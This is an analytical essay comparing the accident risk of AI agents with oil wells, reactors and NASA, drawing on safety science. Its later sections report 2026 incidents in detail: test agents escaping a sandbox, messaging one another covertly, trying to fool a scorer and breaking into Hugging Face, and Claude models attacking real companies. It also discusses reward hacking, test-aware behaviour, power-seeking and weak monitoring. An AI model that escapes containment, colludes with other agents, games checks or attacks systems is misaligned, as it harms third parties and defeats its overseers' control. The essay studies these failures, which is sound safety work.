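The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the industry had become better at managing the risk of a catastrophe. It cited the mandatory management systems, better training in well control, more than 250 new or updated industry standards, and inspections aimed at the riskiest operators.

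The committee found much less progress in how people make decisions, which is what failed at Macondo. It saw no industry-wide effort to improve safety culture. The rules gave companies little guidance on barriers that depend on human action, such as a crew's reading of a pressure test, and tests of workers' competence in critical tasks had barely improved. The committee rated 15 aspects of risk management, and most industry-wide ratings were "concerning" or "neutral", though the best companies did better. These ratings were expert judgements because the committee thought the available data were not sufficient to estimate the risk.

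If the Gulf could expect one blowout like Macondo every 30 years before 2010, the chance of 16 years without another would be about 59 per cent if nothing had improved, and about 77 per cent if the reforms had halved the risk. Going 16 years without one is therefore almost no help in telling these two cases apart. It would take about 90 years without such a blowout to rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence, and by then the industry would be very different.

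Injury rates are more plentiful, but they don't measure the risk of a blowout. The National Academies' *Introduction* (2023) notes that managers were honouring the Deepwater Horizon's crew for their occupational safety record when the well blew out.

Smaller losses of well control are a better indicator, but they are also rare, and the committee found the annual figures too volatile to show a trend. If the average were four a year, about a quarter of years would have two or fewer by chance alone. The mix of installations has also changed, as companies have removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water. This reduces injuries and minor spills but has little effect on the risk of a deepwater blowout.

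Reports of near misses could fill some of the gap. People in American aviation send about 100,000 reports a year to a national system that gives them legal protection for most honest mistakes. The offshore equivalent, SafeOCS, receives data from companies responsible for 92 per cent of production, but it offers workers no such protection, and they seldom report to it directly.

In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board warned that an accident like Macondo could still happen despite the reforms made by then, because of a pressure effect called effective compression. The board blamed this effect for bending the drill pipe out of the shear ram's reach. In 2016 BSEE required a second shear ram in deepwater blowout preventers, but both rams might fail to cut a bent pipe.

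## Do advanced AI systems belong in the same class?

A deepwater well is dangerous because oil and gas push against every barrier in it. A mistake in an AI model's output, by contrast, does no harm until a person or a machine acts on it. Whether AI belongs in the same class as wells and reactors therefore depends largely on what people let it control.

### An AI agent on Perrow's chart

Suppose a small company gives a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, access to its email, accounts and bank. The model now works as an *AI agent*, which means it carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code terminal. It reads suppliers' invoices, writes short programs to match them with orders, and pays them.

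Some of the interactions in this system are hidden. A language model receives both its instructions and the mail it reads as text, so a sentence in a supplier's message can work as a command. The agent thus connects mail and payments, which the company treats as separate. Programs in the system can also affect one another. If the agent changes how one program writes dates to make a report easier to read, another program may read 3 April as 4 March, treat the invoices as overdue and pay them all at once.

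The payments are tightly coupled to the steps before them, because they leave within seconds and the bank may be unable to recover the money. Errors also build up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents as combining the unpredictability of language models with the compounding effects of acting on their own. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a 20-step task has about an 82 per cent chance of finishing without an error. Other parts of the system are loosely coupled, because when the agent drafts a reply or tries a program on a copy of the accounts, nothing happens until someone uses the result.

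Now suppose an employee uses the same model as a chatbot. She pastes in an invoice, reads the answer and decides whether to pay. The model is just as hard to understand, but its mistakes go no further unless she acts on them. On Perrow's chart, the chatbot is complex and loosely coupled, like a university, while the agent is complex and tightly coupled, like a chemical plant. Similarly, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American government site on patient safety, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

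*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that determine whether a person can step in before an AI's mistake becomes an accident. Here they are for the two uses of the model.

| What matters | Chatbot | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the output takes effect | As long as the reader likes | Seconds |
| How much people can observe | The whole answer, though not how the model produced it | A long log of steps |
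| How much attention people pay | The employee reads each answer | Someone may check once a week |
| How easily people can correct a mistake | Ignore the answer | Stop the agent, but the money may be gone |

The company could loosen the coupling cheaply. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, suggest a confirmation screen, so that the system doesn't act until a person agrees. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, is less hopeful about such checks, because operators learn to trust an automated system and approve its requests out of habit. An employee who has to approve 200 correct payments a day will probably stop reading them.

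### What has changed since the first comparisons

Maas, a legal scholar, thought in 2018 that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI programs are opaque, and in financial markets or on a battlefield they act faster than anyone can stop them. He also expected people to make the danger worse, because operators want performance as well as safety, and companies may keep incidents secret when the details could reveal how their product works. Military rivals have the strongest reason to hurry, and he feared a "flash war", in which two automated systems escalate a conflict, much as trading programs have worsened a fall in share prices.

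He made an exception for decisions that pass through slow human institutions. A biased program that advises a court on sentencing does damage, but the court acts slowly enough that somebody may notice the bias. AI agents have weakened this protection because companies now use them to carry out decisions as well as recommend them.

Bianchi and colleagues disagreed with Maas about coupling. They put the AI of the time beside universities on Perrow's chart because "Few systems pipe models together", and expected future AI to move into the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems. That placement was debatable even then, since they also wrote that many language programs were chains of AI models. Their forecast was good, however, and a researcher's blog post, *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, points out that the coupling began to tighten when OpenAI let its chatbot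 use outside services through plug-ins.

Another of their assumptions is now outdated. They did not expect fatal risks "any time soon" because each AI system was specialised for one task, but a single model can now handle email, code and payments. They were right to add two properties that Perrow's chart lacks. AI is widely *available*, so many more people can run it than could build a nuclear reactor, and it is *incomplete*, because developers release it once it works well enough on average. They asked whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

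Perrow's chart also leaves out how much harm an accident would do. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users manipulated it into posting hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy gave Tay their highest rating for accident risk, "catastrophic", because social networks are both complex and tightly coupled, yet Microsoft stood to lose only its reputation. They therefore also rated how much energy a system contains and how far its use has outpaced people's understanding of it. Energy is a poor guide to what software can do, because their scale puts computers in the same class as household appliances, and an agent that could empty a bank account would get a low energy score.

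They estimated the worst possible damage separately, by imagining that a malicious person had taken control of the AI. For a robot vacuum cleaner, their estimate was about $200. In a footnote, they added that a similar robot had caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. If analysts can miss a hazard in a vacuum cleaner, they will probably miss some in a system that writes its own programs.

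The top level of their scheme is its most dated part. They attributed the ability to hide goals or break out of confinement only to *artificial general intelligence*, a hypothetical AI as capable as a person at every kind of task. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments, although nobody had settled whether they were generally intelligent.

Companies now also run agents in groups, which adds coupling between agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of "strong coupling" when agents are too close and too similar, so that a bad pattern in one spreads quickly to the rest. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) uses the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the point at which individually reliable agents become unstable together. There is some evidence that this happens. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on groups of agents inside companies, cites a study of fifteen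 such risks, including collusion and deference to authority. They arose with "non-trivial frequency", and safeguards on the individual agents did not prevent them.

### The argument that AI is not exceptional

That result is what Kroll and colleagues would expect. They argue that safety science already covers AI, and that researchers who treat it as an alien technology are throwing away decades of knowledge. They list six lessons that AI companies have not learned from earlier disasters:

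1. Poor risk perception. Organisations underestimate risk, for example by treating a good test score as proof of safety. The developers of an American health care model worried about bias but used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.
2. Incentives. Growth and deadlines override safety, as they did on the 737 MAX. In AI companies, the people who review safety may have no power to stop a release.
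3. Permanent rush. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to get it back to sea sooner, and later lost it. AI companies justify their own hurry by talking of a race.
4. No bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.
5. Safe components do not make a safe system. Developers add a filter to a model, or a second model to watch the first, and treat the whole as safe.
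6. Kicking the can. Designers push responsibility onto users and operators. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her.

On this view an AI model is one component, and nobody can call it safe without knowing who will use it and for what. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, above all from future inventions, because such questions draw attention away from the organisations that build and use today's systems. A sharper version of this complaint, published on the AI research site AIhub, is that when an agent deletes a company's live software, calling this "autonomous behavior" hides the role of the people who set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. That is a good argument about who should answer for the damage, but it is less help to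 an engineer who has to predict what the agent will do with the permissions it has.

The best evidence that AI is not exceptional comes from the technology industry. Large internet services change constantly and fail in unexpected ways, yet they are very reliable. Kroll and colleagues credit this reliability to a discipline called *site reliability engineering*. Its main tool is an *error budget*, an amount of failure that managers agree to in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrules them must explain the decision afterwards.

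This shows that organisations can manage complex, constantly changing software. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because outages are frequent, obvious and usually reversible, which gives engineers plenty of practice. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, the method accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid certain losses altogether.

The six lessons have a similar limit. They show that AI companies can fail for the same reasons as an aircraft manufacturer or a bank, but they can't rule out other reasons.

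### The argument that the model itself must be trustworthy

Some AI researchers think that an AI system pursuing a goal may behave differently when it is being watched, and may work out where the next barrier is. Oil under pressure will come through any gap, but it does neither of these things.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI needs no hostility to be dangerous. If it chooses actions that help it complete a task, it could seek more resources, more freedom of action or a way to stay switched on, because these may help with almost any task. The paper stresses that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. It also argues that no single property sets AI apart, and that the concern is the combination of planning, tool use, wide deployment and work across many fields.

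A system like this would make it wrong to multiply the failure probabilities of separate barriers, because that calculation assumes the barriers fail independently. An agent that tries one route after another until something works is a shared cause of failure, because the same search tests every barrier for weak points. Both sides can agree on this, since Kroll and colleagues also criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random.

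Engineers can improve a poor test of a shear ram by making the conditions more like those on the seabed. Making a test more realistic helps less if the system can still detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because people had programmed them to. The fear about AI is that training could unintentionally produce the same behaviour, so that a model passes every test and then acts differently in use. People would then need some reason to trust the model itself, beyond its test results and the barriers around it.

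Kroll and colleagues reply that when people understand a complex system poorly, its unexpected behaviour is "just a specific kind of surprise", and not a sign of new abilities. Engineers have met strange surprises before. On one shuttle mission, a crack turned one kind of electronic part into another, and the control units then disagreed about the sensor readings. But trying to contain the crack did not make it spread further. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether Leveson's methods need changing for systems that learn from examples instead of following a written specification, and so concede that there may be a real difference.

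The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues say good behaviour in the model is necessary but not sufficient. Sienicki and Sienicki include organisational failure and competition among the routes to catastrophe. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the principle that safety is a property of the whole system to the loss of control over AI. That seems the right way to combine the two views. An agent that pursues goals is a controller in Leveson's sense, and an unusually difficult one, because nobody wrote its process model or can easily read it.

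A third position is that AI is an ordinary technology whose effects will take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes progress in AI methods from building applications, which is slower, and adopting them, which is slower still. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They therefore favour resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it, over policies that treat AI as a future superintelligence. Resilience suits failures that stay local and leave time for repair. But individual AI systems can act quickly even if the economy adopts them slowly. A company that lets an agent pay its bills has a tightly coupled system, even if its competitors wait ten years to do the same.

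### How AI differs from physical plant

A million users may run exact copies of one AI model, whereas no two oil wells are alike, and this makes shared flaws much worse. Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment once in 1,000 times. A checker that catches nine in ten of these mistakes cuts the rate to one in 10,000. But if the checker is a copy of the same model and misses nine in ten because the same things mislead it, the rate falls only to nine in 10,000. Maas recommended varied AI designs for this reason. One advantage of copies is that a developer who corrects a flaw can correct it in all of them.

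But an update can also spread a fault to every system that installs it. In 2024 a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets. Rapid change also makes test results go out of date. An aircraft carrier's equipment changes slowly, but a company that replaces its AI model every few months has to check each time whether earlier tests still apply. Frequent replacement does mean that a known defect need not stay in service for years.

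Advanced AI systems have poor legibility in almost every respect. Translation programs used to work in stages, and engineers could check the result of each one. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a single network now does the whole job, without those checkpoints. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, because a plausible but false explanation is worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy compare such an explanation to the conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island, which added to the confusion. Maas notes that people may not know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, and so get few warnings before a serious failure. Software is easier to study than an oil well only in the records it can keep. Investigators of the Macondo blowout had to infer much of what happened from a few surviving readings. An AI agent's every action can be logged, though the log won't necessarily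 show why the agent took it.

The largest advantage of AI systems is that they are cheap to test. A developer can run an agent 10,000 times in a simulated office, whereas nobody can blow out a deepwater well that many times to study the results. Engineers at internet companies even cause failures in live services on purpose, to practise recovering from them. If 10,000 runs produce no dangerous action, the true rate under the same conditions is very probably below three in 10,000. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day could still take up to 300 dangerous actions a day at that rate, and the estimate doesn't apply to a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

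Easy rollback also helps, within limits. A developer can often restore yesterday's version of a program in minutes, which no one could do for a reactor core. But restoring the program doesn't bring back money it has paid out or messages it has sent. Rollback is also harder once a company depends on an AI agent and has nobody left who can do the work, so Williams and Yampolskiy recommend keeping a backup that does not use AI. Rollback is impossible for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

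Finally, AI has no long accident record. Barkett and colleagues note that older industries built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents. AI agents can gather experience faster, since 10,000 copies working for a day amount to 27 years of operation, but much of that experience will be routine, and the next model may not share the same faults. Existing records are also poor. A public database of AI failures held 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy looked at it in 2021, and only eight involved any malicious intent. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that definitions of an AI incident were still inconsistent and that people detected incidents too late. Nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI agents, or tell whether it is falling, without an agreed count of incidents and of tasks that went well.

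## What have accidents with AI agents shown so far?

The best-documented accident with AI agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents in a sealed environment. Some of them got onto the internet, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about it on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

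### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing such work, to measure what the models could do without them. It was therefore relying on the test environment to contain the agents.

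OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they all installed software through the same internal service and turned that service into a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

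Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

Investigators differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treats the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI describes it similarly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI model classified about 60 as mainly seeking this and about 30 as looking for answers or for other agents' records. The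 investigators had no time to check the classifications, so the figures are rough. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not deter an agent that wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

These models write out their reasoning as text, which shows that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task. One explained why it carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

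The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and downloaded four private code repositories as well as credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. If the agents had altered those, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

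### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach by acting on warning signs weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

On 12 May, an agent sent the first message to the others, asking for a missing file. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

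On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline, fixed the flaw they had found and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. Testing resumed the next day, and just after midnight on 8 July agents used the new version to reach the internet again.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The President's Commission had found the same lack of "closure" in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island.

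Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover its role came on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own systems. Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

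### Which barriers were missing?

The shared software service was the weakest point in OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI had cut off the agents' direct internet access, but the service could still fetch files from outside. It also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because one component linked parts of the system that its designers thought were separate. After the crash, OpenAI repaired the service, but the agents found another flaw in it. The company didn't start removing the service from the test environment until 20 July. Removing it is closer to Leveson's advice to eliminate a hazard instead of guarding against it.

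The message board also made the agents' failures dependent on one another. If 1,200 isolated agents each look for a way out, one agent's success doesn't help the others. Here, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them for all the others. After an agent found the first way into the company's servers, hundreds of others joined the attack within hours.

OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of some of its agents, mainly those that wrote code for its staff. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software used in its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI designed the tests after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have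 helped only if someone had acted on it, and people had already let testing continue after the alarms of 27 June and 5 July.

Training also contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded during training for copying hidden answers or interfering with systems outside their task, which made both behaviors more common as training went on. Better barriers would contain such agents but wouldn't change what they try to do.

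OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages they sent one another. That sounds like Perrow's definition of a system accident, and it fairly describes what happened in May. It is less convincing for July, because by then OpenAI had already seen agents exchange messages and get onto the internet. As at Macondo, the people in charge could have prevented the accident without understanding every interaction.

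### Three break-ins from one open connection

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations.

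Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company running the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude therefore did not have to escape from anything to get online. Its task was to break into fictional companies, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In Leveson's terms, the people running the test had given Claude the wrong process model.

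In the most serious case, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and took credentials. It also gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

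Anthropic thinks these cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The open connection, a misconfiguration, explains how Claude reached real companies but does not fully explain why it kept going. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised that its target was real. This may mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three unplanned cases.

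Irregular's test environment was a common cause of all three incidents. The models and scenarios differed, but every scenario relied on the same mistaken belief about the connection, which someone checking each scenario separately might have missed. A contractor that tests models for several AI companies could pass such a mistake on to all of them. Each company would then think it had its own safeguards, much as Fukushima's operator thought it had several independent sources of power.

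### How long did detection take?

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at OpenAI exchanged forbidden messages | 12 May | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May | About two weeks |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About two days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | Nine days |
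| Claude broke into three organisations | April, for the earliest cases | Anthropic, by 24 July | About three months, for the earliest |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its network a week before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. One likely reason is that hacking looked less suspicious at OpenAI, where the agents were taking a hacking test. But Hugging Face still took two days, which was too slow. Once the agents could run commands on one of its machines, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several parts of its network. The system was tightly coupled in the sense that the attack spread faster than Hugging Face detected it.

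An AI system at Hugging Face flagged the intrusion, and the company then wanted to use other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. The filters worked as designed but interfered with another safeguard, the investigation, as the pipe ram at Macondo may have interfered with other safeguards there.

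Slow reporting inside OpenAI widened the harm, because the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks after staff had traced an alarm to the message board. The effect of Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. At least one organisation may have gone about three months without knowing of a break-in, and so without being able to cancel credentials or repair weaknesses in response. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it had reached had noticed anything.

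### Warnings, or containment at work?

The reassuring interpretation is that the companies handled these accidents well. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the day after discovering it, invited outside investigators and stopped using the research model on 25 July. Anthropic searched for similar accidents and published what it found. Nobody was hurt, and the harm was tiny compared with that of the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

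The evidence supports the part about disclosure better than the part about containment. OpenAI's announcement led directly to the discovery of accidents that Anthropic had missed for months. But the test environments at both companies failed to contain the agents, and luck may have helped end the attack on Hugging Face. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

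We can't tell from these cases how often such accidents happen. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of its 141,006 total, but this isn't an accident rate, because the company has not said how many of those runs had an open connection. Both companies were also testing models without their usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to break into something. An agent that pays invoices has its usual safeguards and isn't told to break into anything, although it too may face an impossible task.

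It is also unclear how many cases have gone unreported. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note to companies, says that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives some evidence of a wider pattern, reporting that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst of them or at least review the findings.

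Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

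A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Crash investigators do not face this pressure to the same degree.

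## Are AI companies drifting as NASA and BP did?

Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to forbidden messages between agents and saw no need to stop the test. NASA likewise kept flying the shuttle after it found burned O-rings. Barkett and colleagues think the companies building the most advanced AI are under the same pressures that Diane Vaughan found behind the Challenger disaster. If so, a company could follow all its own safety procedures and still drift into catastrophe.

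### Four mechanisms

The first mechanism is *production pressure*. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. People who urge caution then have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the Challenger launch. This is plausible, but the works they cite include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how any company makes decisions today.

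*False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Each model that a company releases without trouble makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive *misalignment* (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) that the company doesn't know about. One of the four claims supporting this argument is Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The report also acknowledges that this experience could be misleading, because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. NASA's 24 safe flights were a poor guide to a launch in the cold for a similar reason.

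*Structural secrecy* occurs when the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who make decisions. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left in protest, and suggest that the teams who look for flaws in a model may have no power to stop its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, supports the point about power. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the evidence on each model, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. They can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so the problem here is the group's weak authority more than secrecy.

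The last mechanism is *erosion of independent oversight*. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees did the regulator's checking on the 737 MAX. "Erosion" doesn't quite fit, because AI companies never had a strong regulator. The lack of one also makes drift harder to recognise. NASA departed from a written standard for its O-rings, but in a young industry common practice becomes the standard. The closest thing to a fixed standard for AI companies is what each has published about its own conduct.

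### A test for drift

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". Staff departures and looser policies could be signs of drift, but they could also come from organisations honestly learning in difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new safety information and make the danger thresholds more precise or stricter. If companies are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench provisions for keeping up with rivals. They have not run this test, but three major revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show how it might work.

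### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 framework lets the company release a model with dangerous capabilities if the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI appears to have rated models with their safeguards in place under the old version.

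The more important change was a new provision that if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company adopted such a provision, the least careful one could pull the others down towards its own standard, even if they all stayed slightly above it. Barkett and colleagues would expect a drifting company to adopt just this kind of provision.

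Other parts of the revision are harder to classify. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced separate reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which looks like learning. OpenAI also moved to more automated testing, partly because it was releasing models more often. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

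### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. The policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet those requirements in time, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

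In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
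- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

Only the first reason is clearly about safety information, and it would normally justify more caution. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, which is the opposite of what NASA did. It complained that ambiguous results gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The company also learned from the RAND finding that it could not keep a promise. But its decision to drop the promise and keep building depended on what competitors and governments were doing. By the proposed test, version 3.0 therefore looks more like drift than learning.

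Still, the engineers Vaughan studied at NASA did not notice how far their standards had slipped, whereas Anthropic announced the change, explained it, and promised to report the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. That is closer to a deliberate trade-off than to the normalisation of deviance. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

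### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI announced stricter rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and said it would revise its framework again. It gave two reasons, both based on safety information: the break-in and early evidence that its new model Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for hacking ability. The new rules also require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much as running them.

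This is the best example of learning among the three, but many of NASA's reforms after Challenger did not last. Whether OpenAI keeps paying for the monitoring will become clear only after several years without incidents and with competitors close behind.

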